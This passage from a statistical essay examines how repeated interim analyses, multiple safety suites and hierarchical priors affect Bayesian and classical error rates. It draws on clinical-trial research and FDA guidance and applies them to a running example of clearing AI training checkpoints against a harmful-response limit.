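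A more sceptical prior, with a standard deviation of 0.05, pulled early results strongly towards zero and kept the error rate to 4% even with 500 analyses. It also lowered the chance of detecting the real effect, to 61% with one analysis and 70% with 500.

These error rates assume a treatment effect of exactly zero. Massonnaud and colleagues also calculated how often a treatment is actually effective when a trial declares it effective, which is what a Bayesian wants to know. They drew each trial's true effect from one distribution, which they call the reviewer's prior, and analysed the data with another, the investigator's prior.

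When both priors had a standard deviation of 0.25, the odds that a positive conclusion was right were 332 to 1 with one analysis and 22 to 1 with 500. The share of positive conclusions that were wrong therefore rose from about 0.3% to 4.3%. It rose more when the reviewer expected much smaller effects than the investigator did. With standard deviations of 0.05 for the reviewer and 10 for the investigator, the odds started at 19 to 1 and fell to 2.2 to 1, so nearly a third of positive conclusions were wrong.

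A rule for abandoning unpromising trials early didn't reliably help. It reduced the number of useless treatments that passed, but it also stopped some trials of effective ones. In one case with mismatched priors and 50 analyses, the odds that a positive conclusion was right fell from 3.3 to 2.4 with the rule. A developer who adds an early "fail" rule to a testing plan shouldn't assume the rule makes up for frequent chances to pass.

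### Why the posterior is still calibrated

The fall from 332 to 22 is compatible with the Bayesian claim that reported odds are calibrated under any stopping rule. Every trial that declared its treatment effective did so with a posterior probability of error below 5%. If the true effects come from the analyst's prior, the share of wrong conclusions equals the average of those probabilities, so it is also below 5%. The odds that a positive conclusion is right are then at least 19 to 1.

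With a single analysis, the average posterior error probability of positive conclusions is usually far below the 5% ceiling, because many trials end with overwhelming evidence. When the data are analysed after every measurement, a trial stops as soon as it crosses the threshold, so nearly all positive conclusions have a posterior error probability just under 5%. The results of Massonnaud and colleagues fit this explanation closely. When both priors had a standard deviation of 0.05 or 0.1, the odds that a positive conclusion was correct were 19 to 1 with 500 analyses, and they were never lower when the priors matched.

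The same thing happens in the running example. If a million checkpoints have rates spread evenly from 0 to 100%, the uniform prior is exactly right. A single look after 200 prompts clears about 24,900 of them, and 184 of those (0.7%) are over the limit. Looking after every response clears about 32,200, and 1,580 of those (4.9%) are over the limit. The larger group includes every checkpoint cleared by the single look, plus about 7,300 that passed on an early run of good results but would have failed if testing had continued to 200 prompts. Of these additional checkpoints, 19% are over the limit.

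So the evaluator who reported 4.9% and her colleague who waited both told the truth, but the colleague had stronger results because the frequent looks left the first evaluator with less information. Massonnaud and colleagues conclude that Bayesian trials are "no less affected" by repeated analyses than classical ones. That is fair as a statement about how often decisions are wrong, but it doesn't mean that the posterior needs a correction when the prior is right.

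They also point out that with continuous looks a reader learns almost nothing new from the final posterior, because the threshold fixes it in advance. An outside reviewer who thinks the limit should have been 4% gets little help from 58 harmless responses, because they leave a 9% probability that θ exceeds 4%.

The 5% ceiling no longer holds when the prior is wrong. In the earlier example, half of the developer's checkpoints had a rate of 2% and half had a rate of 6%. If the developer tests each checkpoint once with 200 prompts, 1.0% of those it clears are over the limit. If it checks the results after every response, the figure rises to 6.7%, even though every posterior probability its evaluators reported was below 5%. The faulty prior goes unnoticed in the single test because 200 prompts provide enough data to outweigh it.

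### Which properties survive repeated looks

In *Is Repeated Bayesian Interim Analysis Consequence-Free?*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2025) distinguish the properties that still hold under repeated interim analysis from those that don't. Two of the five authors work at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) but write in a personal capacity.

Their proofs and simulations both show that if the analyst's prior matches the distribution of true effects, early stopping leaves the posterior mean correct on average, and 95% credible intervals (ranges that hold 95% of the posterior probability) still contain the true value 95% of the time. Even then, early stopping increases the share of positive conclusions that are wrong, the chance that an ineffective treatment passes, and the typical size of the error in the estimate. The error grows because trials that stop early have less data. If the prior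 doesn't match, early stopping can worsen any of these five properties.

One set of simulations resembles the running example, because each patient either responded to the treatment or didn't. The treatment counted as effective if more than 60% of patients would respond. The true response rates came from a distribution centred on 50%, and each trial had at most 100 patients. Liu and colleagues ran 50,000 trials with no interim looks, with looks after 40 and 70 patients, and with a look after every patient from the 20th onwards. The table gives results for an analyst whose prior matched the true distribution and for one with a narrow, optimistic prior centred on 70%.

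| Measure | Analyst's prior | No interim looks | Two interim looks | Look after every patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive conclusions that are wrong | Matching | 4.6% | 9.5% | 19.3% |
| | Optimistic | 12.2% | 26.5% | 40.4% |
| Ineffective treatments that pass | Matching | 1.8% | 4.1% | 10.1% |
| | Optimistic | 5.9% | 16.0% | 30.9% |
| 95% intervals that contain the true rate | Matching | 95.0% | 94.9% | 95.0% |
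| | Optimistic | 71.3% | 69.2% | 65.2% |

The 19.3% error rate in the first row, where the priors match, is below the ceiling of 31.1%. The ceiling is 31.1% rather than 5% because this design declared a treatment effective once the posterior probability passed 68.9%, not 95%. Liu and colleagues had chosen that cutoff because it kept wrong conclusions just under 5% in a trial with no interim looks. The optimistic analyst's error rate, 40.4%, is above the ceiling.

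A developer could tune such a clearance threshold on past tests that each had a single look, and find that a lenient threshold gave an acceptable error rate. If its evaluators then looked more often without changing the threshold, the error rate would rise, even with a perfect prior. A threshold of 5% on the posterior probability is safer, because under a correct prior it limits the error rate however often they look.

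A prior can also be wrong in the safe direction. When the analyst's prior was narrow and centred on 50%, she was more sceptical of high response rates than the true distribution warranted, and only 6.3% of her positive conclusions were wrong with a look after every patient. Liu and colleagues mention a deliberately conservative prior as an alternative to a stricter threshold, but warn that its results may be hard to interpret. Such a prior is chosen to offset the number of looks, so it no longer describes what anyone believes.

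### The dispute over error rates in Bayesian designs

Statisticians mostly agree on these calculations. They disagree about which of the numbers a regulator should control.

Arjas and Gasbarra (2026), in *Is control of type I error rate needed*, want to directly limit the posterior probability that the treatment falls short. The regulator would choose a prior and a tolerance, such as 5%, and the trial could declare success once that probability dropped below the tolerance. Under that prior, the probability that a declared success is false stays below the tolerance whatever the timing of the looks, and nobody has to simulate error rates beforehand. The regulator's prior determines when the trial can declare success, while the sponsor's own prior determines when to give up, because each party suffers the consequences of a different mistake.

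They call it inconsistent to run a Bayesian analysis and then require it to meet a classical error rate. If a regulator caps the type I error rate, every planned look makes it harder to detect a real effect, even though looking doesn't change the evidence in the data. Liu and colleagues cite the statistician Frank Harrell as also holding that analysts can use posterior probabilities for decisions as often as they like. *Wedding Bayesian and Frequentist Designs Created a Mess*, on Harrell's website, describes a trial that planned to use a flat prior, with posterior probability cutoffs of 0.99 at its one interim look and 0.964 at the end. A final probability of 0.96 would have fallen short. Harrell objects that the calculation of a type I error rate uses none of the study's results.

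On the other side, Liu and colleagues recommend adjusting the threshold to allow for the repeated looks, and Massonnaud and colleagues regard the type I error rate as essential for Bayesian trials too. Their best argument is that an error rate averaged over a prior will satisfy only people who accept that prior. The error rate at the null value is the worst case for every prior, so even a sceptic can rely on it.

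In the running example, with a look after every response and a maximum of 200 prompts, the chance of clearing a checkpoint that is over the limit is at most 12.2%, no matter how the rates are distributed. Averaged over the uniform prior, the chance is 0.17%. The average is so low because that prior puts most of the over-limit checkpoints at rates like 30% or 80%, which any test would catch. The average would badly mislead a developer whose over-limit checkpoints tend to have rates of 6% or 7%.

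Massonnaud and colleagues found that an investigator who aims for an average error rate of exactly 5% under her own prior can get a very lenient rule. With a standard deviation of 0.25 and one analysis, she could declare a treatment effective at a posterior probability of only 70%. A reviewer who expects smaller effects would consider this rule much worse than making no adjustment.

But a Bayesian also can't work out from a low type I error rate alone how likely a cleared checkpoint is to be over the limit. Suppose 90% of a developer's checkpoints are just over the limit and the other 10% have a rate of 1%. A single test of 200 prompts clears only 2.6% of the bad ones, which is what a classical evaluator wants. Even so, about 20% of the checkpoints it clears are over the limit, because so many of the checkpoints tested are bad. Identifying this problem requires a prior, i.e. a view about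 how common bad checkpoints are.

Others have tried not to take a side. In *On Bayesian Sequential Clinical Trial Designs*, Zhou and Ji (2021) argue that the need for an adjustment depends on the perspective, and consider a frequentist-oriented and a calibrated one separately. Ryan, Brock and colleagues set out the arguments for and against adjustment in *Do we need to adjust for interim analyses*. According to Massonnaud and colleagues, Ryan's group favours basing decisions on the whole posterior distribution and on effects large enough to matter, not on a test alone. That is good advice for the final report, but somebody still has to choose a rule for deciding whether to stop or continue at an interim look.

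For clearing checkpoints, the case for controlling the error rate at the limit seems stronger the more outsiders have to trust the result. A developer deciding whether to test for another week can reasonably act on its own prior. But a regulator or outside assessor has no reason to accept that prior, and the developer has a commercial interest in choosing a favourable one.

### What the FDA asks of Bayesian trials

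The FDA's nonbinding draft guidance, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (January 2026), allows for both positions. It recommends that sponsors specify their criteria for success in advance, usually as a minimum posterior probability that the effect is larger than some value, and describes three ways to choose that minimum.

A sponsor can calibrate the success criterion to a type I error rate, typically 2.5%. The FDA considers this suitable when a trial uses Bayesian methods to manage a complicated adaptive design, or when the prior expresses a lack of information. If the prior accurately summarises what people knew before the trial, the sponsor can instead take the posterior probability at face value. The sponsor can also set the criterion by weighing the harm of approving an ineffective drug against the harm of rejecting an effective one.

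In the blog post *fda guidance on bayesian clinical trials* (2026), a commentator wrote that listing type I calibration first "does not sound encouraging" and pointed to Harrell's example of what can go wrong.

For trials with interim looks, the FDA wants a success criterion for each decision point. If the sponsor has calibrated the design to a type I error rate, the criteria together have to control the overall rate. Sponsors who take another route still have to show how the design would perform. They simulate trials using a range of "design priors" for the true effect, including pessimistic ones, then analyse the results with the prior they intend to use (the analysis prior) to check whether wrong decisions remain rare when the two priors differ. The FDA warns that results depend more on the analysis prior at an early look, when the sample is small.

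An evaluation team could use most of this directly. The uniform prior in the running example reflects a lack of information, so the FDA's approach would point towards calibration and a stricter threshold at each look. A team with a long record of similar checkpoints could argue for taking its posterior at face value. It would then need to repeat the calculation for less favorable distributions, such as the mixture of 2% and 6% checkpoints that raised wrong clearances to 6.7%.

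### Choosing the threshold from the costs

So far the 5% threshold on the posterior probability has been a convention. A Bayesian can instead derive a threshold from how bad the mistakes would be, which is the FDA's third route.

Let L be the cost of clearing a checkpoint that is over the limit, and D the cost of holding back one that is acceptable. The delay might mean a couple of weeks of lost training, like OpenAI's pause in August 2026. If p is the posterior probability that the checkpoint is over the limit, clearing it costs pL on average and holding it back costs (1 − p)D. The evaluator should therefore prefer clearance when

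p < D ÷ (D + L).

A threshold of 5% is right if a false clearance is 19 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold should be 1%, and under the uniform prior the evaluators need 89 harmless responses in a row. If it is 999 times as bad, the threshold should be 0.1%, and they need 134. For a model that could help someone carry out a serious cyberattack, a ratio of 19 seems low.

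The formula also treats every checkpoint over the limit as equally bad. After 58 harmless responses, a checkpoint that is over the limit has an average rate of 6.6% under the uniform prior, so most checkpoints wrongly cleared at that point would be only slightly over. L should be smaller if a rate of 6.6% does only slightly more harm than a rate of 5%, but not if the danger rises steeply at the limit.

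A more serious gap is that the formula only compares clearing the checkpoint with holding it back, while evaluators at an interim look can also continue testing. Viele, in *If Bayesian inference doesn't depend on the experimental design*, asks whether a rule that is appropriate at the end of a trial is also appropriate at every interim analysis. In general it isn't, because of this third option, even if type I error is not a concern.

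Suppose that clearing a checkpoint that is over the limit is 19 times as bad as delaying one unnecessarily (L = 19D), and that the first 58 responses are all harmless. The probability that the checkpoint is over the limit is then 4.85%, so clearing it now has an expected loss of 0.92D, slightly less than the 0.95D from holding it back. If the evaluators instead run another 142 prompts before deciding, the checkpoint has an 83% chance, under the uniform prior, of still passing at 200. Only 0.4% of the checkpoints that pass will be over the limit, compared with about a quarter of those that fail. Counting both kinds of mistake, the expected loss falls to 0.19D, so the extra prompts are worth running unless they cost more than 0.73D.

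Automated tests usually cost far less than that. When another batch costs little, evaluators should demand much stronger evidence before they stop testing and clear a checkpoint than they would if no more data were available. Further testing can never save more than pL, the expected loss from clearing the checkpoint now, so a rough rule is to stop once pL is smaller than the cost of the next batch. If a batch costs 1% of D and L is still 19D, testing should stop when p falls below about 0.05%, which takes 147 harmless responses in a row. The best stopping point may come somewhat earlier, because a real batch wouldn't remove all the uncertainty.

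Arjas and Gasbarra use similar reasoning to let an inconclusive trial end when the expected cost of continuing exceeds the expected gain. Evaluators could do the same with a checkpoint whose rate of harmful responses stays close to the limit. If the rate is about 5% after several hundred prompts, they may do better to stop and treat the checkpoint as not cleared than to keep testing until it passes by chance.

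## Judging several checkpoints and many tests together

Suppose a checkpoint gives 40 harmless responses in a row, and after another week of training the next checkpoint gives 18 more. If one checkpoint had given all 58, then starting from the uniform prior, the probability that its rate of harmful responses was over the 5% limit would be 4.85%, low enough to clear it. But the new checkpoint has given only 18, and based on those alone the probability is 38%.

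The stopping-rule result doesn't settle which figure is right. With k checkpoints, the probability of the whole record is

L₁(θ₁) × L₂(θ₂) × … × Lₖ(θₖ) × c,

where L₁(θ₁) is the likelihood from the first checkpoint's responses, and so on, and c covers every decision to stop, continue or move to the next checkpoint. The factor c cancels under the same conditions as before. The evaluator must then multiply the likelihoods by a joint prior, which gives a probability to every combination of the k rates. If her joint prior makes the two rates independent, the first 40 responses tell her nothing about the new checkpoint, and her answer is 38%. If it makes them identical, her answer is 4.85%. A realistic prior gives something in between.

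She also needs a joint prior if she runs many suites on a single checkpoint. (For now, assume that the results don't influence how the developer trains the next checkpoint.)

### How the decision rule determines which error grows

Suppose a developer runs 20 independent tests on an acceptable checkpoint and halts training if any of them raises an alarm. If each test has a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of no alarm is 0.95²⁰, or 36%, so the developer halts training unnecessarily 64% of the time. The 200-prompt test in the running example has a similar false-alarm rate, because a checkpoint with a true rate of 1% fails it about 5% of the time.

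A developer who needs only one pass has the opposite problem, because each extra test is another chance of a false clearance. Suppose ten successive checkpoints are all just over the limit, and the developer will release any that passes a fresh test. If each test has a false-clearance rate of 5%, the chance that at least one checkpoint passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. At the running example's rate of 2.6%, it is about 23%. Drug companies can have the same problem. *Using Bayesian statistics in confirmatory clinical trials in the regulatory setting* gives the example of a heart failure drug that would count as a success if it reduced deaths, reduced hospital admissions or improved quality of life. A useless drug therefore has three chances to "win".

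Now suppose the developer clears a checkpoint only if it passes all 20 suites. A checkpoint that is over the limit on at least one suite will pass that suite by luck at most 5% of the time, and having to pass the other 19 as well cannot make a false clearance more likely. The developer therefore needs no correction to keep the false clearance rate at or below 5%, however many suites there are and however closely their results are related. Statisticians call this an intersection-union test.

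Requiring a model to pass every test is the same rule as halting training when any test raises an alarm, so a developer who gets this protection without correcting for multiple tests also gets the 64% false alarm rate.

Spotify applies both kinds of rule when it tests changes to its product. In *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024) explain that a change has to improve at least one success metric, such as minutes of music played, without harming any guardrail metric, such as minutes of podcasts played, by more than a set amount. They prove that only the success metrics need a stricter significance level. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. With 2 success metrics and 10 guardrails, Schultzberg (2026) divides by 2 instead of 12 in *Nobody Puts Bonferroni in a Corner*, so each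 success metric gets a significance level of 2.5% instead of 0.4%. But a decision to abort an experiment needs a correction across all the metrics, because any of them can trigger it.

Most safety suites work like guardrails, and their drawback is the number of acceptable checkpoints they hold back. Drug trials have the same problem when regulators require a drug to succeed on several endpoints (measured outcomes), as they do for conditions such as migraine. The FDA's guidance on multiple endpoints lists this requirement among the cases where the type I error rate doesn't rise or no statistical adjustment is needed. But according to *Blinded versus unblinded estimation of a correlation coefficient*, a drug with an 80% chance of success on each of two independent endpoints has only a 64% chance of succeeding on both. A trial can make up for this by recruiting more patients. *Which endpoints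 should be applied in interventional trials?* gives an example that needs 64 patients per group for one endpoint, 78 if success on either of two is enough, and 83 if the drug must succeed on both.

Evaluators can instead collect more responses. If they use 330 prompts per suite rather than 200 and allow at most 9 harmful responses on each, a checkpoint that is over the limit on any suite still passes less than 5% of the time. A checkpoint with a harmful-response rate of 1% on all 20 suites fails at least one of them only about 4% of the time.

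A bad checkpoint has to pass several tests by chance only if it is bad in several ways, so using many tests doesn't justify relaxing each one. A checkpoint just over the limit on two independent suites passes both 0.25% of the time, but one that is dangerous only at cyberattacks has to pass only the cyberattack suite by chance.

The all-pass rule also limits the chance of wrongly passing a bad checkpoint only for each checkpoint separately. If a developer runs all 20 suites on ten checkpoints and releases any that passes them all, the chance of releasing a bad one can again be as high as 40%, because each checkpoint might be over the limit on only one suite.

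How much the false alarms matter depends on what an alarm triggers. If it leads only to a "deep dive" like OpenAI's, the developer may be content to limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false. Halting a training run, however, is an individual decision with serious consequences. Schultzberg argues that limiting the false discovery rate does not suit such decisions, though it does suit fields like genomics, where researchers search thousands of candidates and expect many real effects.

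### The probability that every rate is acceptable

A Bayesian evaluator has the same problem when she combines her conclusions. Suppose she has tested 20 checkpoints and considers each 95% likely to be safe. If the 20 conclusions are independent, the probability that all the checkpoints are safe is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. If the checkpoints are either all safe or all unsafe, it is 95%. If she knows that exactly one is unsafe but has no idea which, it is zero, even though each checkpoint is still 95% likely to be safe. The expected number of unsafe checkpoints is one in all three cases.

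Each of her 20 statements is correct and needs no adjustment for the other 19. But a reader who concludes from them that the checkpoints are probably all safe may be badly wrong, and can't check this without the joint posterior. Most Bayesian software produces thousands of simulated draws from this posterior, so the evaluator only has to calculate the share in which every rate is below its limit.

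Whether the developer needs this joint probability depends on how harms combine across suites. If they add up, the expected total depends only on the individual probabilities. If one dangerous capability is enough to make a release disastrous, the developer needs the probability that the model has none.

Suppose the developer wants to be 95% sure that a checkpoint is within the limit on all 20 suites. If the probability of being over the limit is at most 0.25% for each suite, the probability of being over it on at least one suite is at most 5%, however the rates are related. Under the uniform prior, this takes 116 harmless responses per suite, twice the 58 needed to clear a single suite. A classical evaluator who requires the checkpoint to pass every suite needs only 59 per suite, whether there are two suites or 200, because she only limits how often a bad checkpoint passes. The Bayesian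 limits the probability that a cleared checkpoint is over the limit on at least one suite, and each extra suite can add to that probability.

Separate uniform priors are a poor basis for this calculation. If the rates are independent, these priors imply a chance of about 1 in 10²⁶, before testing, that the checkpoint is within the limit on all 20 suites, which is implausibly low for a model worth testing. An evaluator with these priors would also learn nothing about the twentieth suite from seeing the checkpoint pass the other 19.

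### Learning how common real problems are

A better joint prior can replace a classical correction for multiple testing. Scott and Berger (2010) show how in *Bayes and empirical-Bayes multiplicity adjustment in the variable-selection problem*, which considers an analyst deciding which of many possible inputs affect an outcome. If she gives each of 100 independent inputs a seemingly neutral 50% chance of a real effect, she commits in advance to expecting about 50 real effects, give or take 5. Her standard for accepting any one input stays the same however many she tries, so false findings accumulate. Bayes factors don't solve this, because although they penalise complicated explanations, the Bayes factor between two given explanations doesn't change when she adds more candidates.

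Scott and Berger's remedy is to treat the proportion of real effects as unknown and learn it from the data. With a uniform prior on that proportion, the prior odds against one particular effect being the only real one, compared with none being real, are 30 to 1 with 30 candidates and 60 to 1 with 60. If nine effects are already taken as real, the odds against a particular tenth are only about 2 to 1 and 4 to 1, because nine real effects suggest that real effects are common.

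The same approach works for alarms. Suppose each of 20 suites raises an alarm 90% of the time if the checkpoint has the hazard it tests for, and 5% of the time if it doesn't. If one suite raises an alarm, an evaluator who gives each hazard a separate 50% prior puts the probability that this hazard is real at 95%. If she instead learns the proportion of real hazards from all 20 suites, starting from a uniform prior, the probability is 50%, because she would expect one false alarm from 20 suites even if the checkpoint were harmless. If five suites raise alarms, the second method gives each of those five hazards an 84% probability of being real.

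A developer with a 5% threshold shouldn't clear the checkpoint in either case. A learned proportion makes a single alarm less convincing but doesn't justify ignoring it.

Scott and Berger tested the method on simulated data with 10 real effects and up to 90 pure noise inputs. They counted an input as a finding if its posterior probability was at least 50%. With 90 noise inputs, the fixed 50% prior produced 10 false findings, and the learned proportion produced none. But the method also missed some real effects. As the number of noise inputs rose from 1 to 90, the probability for one moderate effect fell from 91% to 34%, and for a weaker one from 89% to 5%. An analyst who knew the true proportion of real effects would still have given these two only 52% and 11%, so much of the loss comes from the difficulty of detecting a weak effect among so many candidates. Because a missed effect could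 be a missed hazard, a safety evaluator should start investigating at a probability far below 50% and avoid adding suites that no checkpoint would fail.

Empirical Bayes, a common shortcut, uses the single proportion of real hazards that best fits the data. Scott and Berger warn that this proportion can be exactly zero or one, which makes the analyst certain on slight evidence. For example, if one suite in 20 raises an alarm, the observed alarm rate of 5% equals the false-alarm rate, so the best-fitting proportion is zero. The shortcut then gives that suite a 0% chance of having found a real hazard, while the full calculation gives 50%.

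### Partial pooling

Evaluators usually want to know how high a rate is, not just whether a hazard exists. Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009), in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*, recommend a multilevel model, also called a hierarchical model, for estimating many related quantities. It treats the true values as draws from a common distribution and learns that distribution from the data. If the common distribution has mean μ and standard deviation σ, and one group has a measured value y with standard error s, the estimate for that group is

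(μ/σ² + y/s²) ÷ (1/σ² + 1/s²).

Partial pooling estimates each group's value as a weighted average of the group's own measurement and the common mean. The estimate moves closer to the mean when the measurement is noisier or the groups are more alike. Partial pooling therefore moves the estimates towards each other, whereas a classical correction leaves them unchanged and widens the intervals around them.

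Gelman and colleagues tried the multilevel model on simulated data based on a study of coaching for the SAT, an American university admissions test, in eight schools. The true effects of coaching differed little between schools, with a standard deviation of 5 points, and the measurements had standard errors of 9 to 18 points. They ran 1,000 simulations and compared all 28 pairs of schools in each. Uncorrected classical analysis produced at least one significant difference in 47% of the simulations, compared with 5% for the multilevel model. Only 63% of the significant differences from the classical analysis were in the right direction, compared with 89% of those from the multilevel model.

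A Bayesian evaluator who gave each school a separate flat prior would have got the classical intervals, and so the same 47%. The protection comes from the common distribution, which lets the evaluator learn from all eight schools that their effects are similar.

Partial pooling has less effect when the groups really differ. In a comparison of maths scores across American states, the differences were large, and the multilevel model supported more confident claims than the classical correction did.

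Gelman and colleagues also reject the classical focus on type I errors, because they rarely believe that two groups are exactly equal. They worry more about getting the direction or size of a difference wrong. This concern fits decisions about clearing checkpoints quite well, since the mistake to avoid there is reporting a rate of 2% when the true rate is 6%.

Their method depends on the groups being exchangeable, meaning that the analyst has no advance reason to expect any particular group to be higher than another. An analyst who has such a reason should build it into the model. Gelman and colleagues say that measurements taken at several times may need a model of the trend, and they wouldn't treat 120 combinations of outcome, treatment, sex and race as exchangeable. Checkpoints aren't exchangeable either, because neighbouring ones resemble each other more than distant ones and training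 may push a rate steadily in one direction.

### Hierarchical models for AI evaluations

*HiBayES* is a software package from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models. It fits statistical models of this kind to the logs of AI evaluations. In the *HiBayES* paper, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) treat each count of correct answers as binomial, like the count of harmful responses in the running example. They model the log-odds of success, log[p/(1 − p)], with terms for the AI model, the subject area and the type of task, and give related terms a common distribution.

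In one example, Luettgau and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate the performance of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. The estimated success rate was 47% for coding (95% interval 44% to 49%) and 84% for reasoning (95% interval 83% to 85%). Averaging all the answers would have overstated Claude's overall ability, because there were so many more reasoning questions. Another example used GAIA, a set of 165 tasks for AI agents, with only 10 attempts per task because each attempt was expensive. Agents tended to pass a task on every attempt or on none, so the researchers gave each task its own success rate.

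They write that users need no adjustment for multiple comparisons because the method estimates all the parameters simultaneously in one model, but this is too broad. Simultaneous estimation doesn't correct anything if each parameter has its own flat prior. The correction comes from the parameters' common distribution, and it works only as well as that distribution describes the real differences. The common distribution also doesn't provide a decision rule or turn 20 separate intervals into a joint statement about all 20 parameters.

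The software's users should also be careful with Luettgau and colleagues' rule for declaring two AI models equivalent. Under this rule, two models perform equally well if the narrower of their 95% intervals lies entirely inside the wider one. But an interval can be wide simply because the evaluators collected little data. Suppose earlier checkpoints had a harmful-response rate of 2% (95% interval 1% to 3%), and a short test of a new checkpoint gives 4% (0.1% to 7.9%). They would count as equivalent, although based on the new test alone there is a 31% chance that the new checkpoint's rate is above 5%.

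Two other recent papers also use hierarchical models. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares four methods and reports that those ignoring how the data were grouped gave biased estimates, which could make two models look different when they aren't. On agent tasks, hierarchical Bayesian estimates of the effect of reasoning effort were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than estimates from the cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole groups of results. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, separate the noise from running an agent repeatedly on one task from the real differences between tasks. Evaluators can reduce the noise by repeating each task, but they need new tasks to reduce the uncertainty caused by differences between tasks.

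*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) combines a hierarchical model with early stopping. Its method stops repeating an item once the AI model's behaviour on it is consistent, and ends the test once the interval for overall performance is narrow enough, skipping any remaining items. This saves money, but it means treating the skipped items as similar to the tested ones, even though one of them could have revealed a rare and dangerous failure.

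The worked examples in *HiBayES* compare subject areas, models and levels of reasoning effort, not successive checkpoints. *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?* (2026), a study of how language models learn grammar, comes closer, because it analyses 72 separately trained models together. It gives each test item and each training run its own term. An evaluator could adapt this by replacing the run with a checkpoint, so that the log-odds of a harmful response to prompt i at checkpoint t are

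μ + aᵢ + bₜ.

Here μ is the overall level, aᵢ measures how often prompt i provokes harm and bₜ is the checkpoint's own contribution. The term aᵢ matters when every checkpoint gets the same prompts, because a few difficult prompts can make all the results rise or fall together. To allow for gradual change during training, the evaluator can set bₜ equal to bₜ₋₁ plus a random step, which requires a prior for the size of that step.

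### How far a new checkpoint may have drifted

A prior borrowed from another problem could seriously mislead an evaluator here. In two of their examples, Luettgau and colleagues use a prior that puts the spread between groups at around 0.1 in log-odds. They had enough data, thousands of answers, to outweigh this prior, and they found much larger differences. If the harmful-response rate is 2%, an increase of 0.1 in log-odds raises it to about 2.2%. A rise from 2% to 6% is an increase of 1.14, which an evaluator using this prior would consider practically impossible before testing.

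The formula for partial pooling shows what is at stake, if we measure drift in percentage points to keep the arithmetic simple. Suppose the earlier checkpoints give a rate of 2% with a standard error of 0.5 points. A new checkpoint measures 6% with a standard error of 2 points, which is roughly what 140 prompts would give. Let τ be the standard deviation of the drift between checkpoints. Before testing the new checkpoint, the evaluator expects a rate of 2% with a variance of

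0.5² + τ².

If τ is 0.5 points, this variance is 0.5. The new measurement has a variance of 4, so it gets a weight of 0.5/4.5, or 11%, and the estimate is 2 + 0.11 × 4 = 2.4%. If τ is 3 points, the variance is 9.25, the weight is 70% and the estimate is 4.8%.

The value of τ makes an even greater difference to the decision. The probability that the new checkpoint is over the 5% limit is 0.006% with τ at 0.5 and 45% with τ at 3. It would be 69% on the new measurement alone, with a flat prior. If the evaluator clears a checkpoint only when this probability is below 5%, she clears this one if she thinks τ is below about 1.2 points. The new result hardly helps her choose between the two values of τ, since a measurement of 6% is less than twice as probable with τ at 3 as with τ at 0.5.

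She could estimate τ from earlier checkpoints, but a handful of them won't give a precise estimate, and their drift may be a poor predictor of later drift. The amount of drift also depends on the measure. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) compares models trained with and without an extra first stage. On a test of grammar, they typically differed by a few points, less than the variation between checkpoints of a single run. In five or six of 12 pairs, the direction of the difference depended on which checkpoints were averaged. But changing the choice of checkpoints moved the average gains on other tasks by at most 0.3 points.

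Drift can also vary within a run. *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (2026) saved checkpoints more often near the start of training, because behaviour changes rapidly then. A single value of τ for the whole run would be too small for the early checkpoints or too large for the late ones. In post-training, a new source of training data or a new reward might require a larger τ, even if behaviour changed little in the previous month.

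Drug companies take a comparable risk when they "borrow" data from earlier trials. If the new patients differ from the old ones, the old data bias the estimate. The FDA's 2026 draft guidance on Bayesian methods covers such borrowing.

### Allowing for sudden jumps

A normal distribution with a small τ gives large changes almost no probability, so even an alarming result has little effect on the estimate. If the new checkpoint's measured rate were 12% instead of 6%, with the same standard error, the evaluator with τ at 0.5 would estimate a rate of 3.1% and a 0.2% probability that the rate is over the limit. She would clear the checkpoint even though its measured rate was more than twice the limit.

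She can avoid this by allowing for two kinds of change. Suppose she thinks there is a 90% chance of ordinary drift, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and a 10% chance of a jump, with a standard deviation of 3 points. She works out how probable the new measurement was under each possibility, uses this to update the 10%, and averages the two sets of conclusions. The table compares her results with those from a single value of τ.

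| Prior for the change since earlier checkpoints | New measurement 6%: estimate | New measurement 6%: chance of being over 5% | New measurement 12%: estimate | New measurement 12%: chance of being over 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small drift only (0.5 points) | 2.4% | 0.006% | 3.1% | 0.2% |
| Large drift only (3 points) | 4.8% | 45% | 9.0% | 99% |
| 90% small drift, 10% jump | 2.9% | 8% | 8.9% | 98% |

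After a measurement of 6%, a jump is still unlikely (17%), so she continues to rely mostly on the earlier checkpoints. After a measurement of 12%, she is 99% sure there has been a jump and almost ignores the earlier checkpoints.

A single distribution with heavy tails, such as the Cauchy, has a similar effect, and using one doesn't oblige her to believe every surprising result. Gelman and colleagues used such a prior to reanalyze a survey in which 52% of the children of very attractive parents were girls, compared with 44% for other parents. The survey was too small to show that attractive parents are more likely to have daughters. Even with the heavy-tailed prior, the probability that they are was only 58%.

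The decision depends heavily on the probability of a jump. In the example with a measurement of 6%, the evaluator clears the checkpoint only if she thought beforehand that the chance of a jump was below about 6%. She could learn this chance from experience, as Scott and Berger learn the proportion of real effects. If she starts with a uniform prior on the chance of a jump and then sees ten intervals between checkpoints without one, the chance for the next interval is 1 in 12, or 8%, and she holds the checkpoint back. After 20 intervals without a jump, the chance is 1 in 22, or 4.5%, and she clears it. But this calculation treats every interval as the same kind of event. If the developer has just switched from teaching the model to follow instructions to rewarding it for completing long tasks, 20 intervals without a jump in the earlier stage are weak evidence about the new one.

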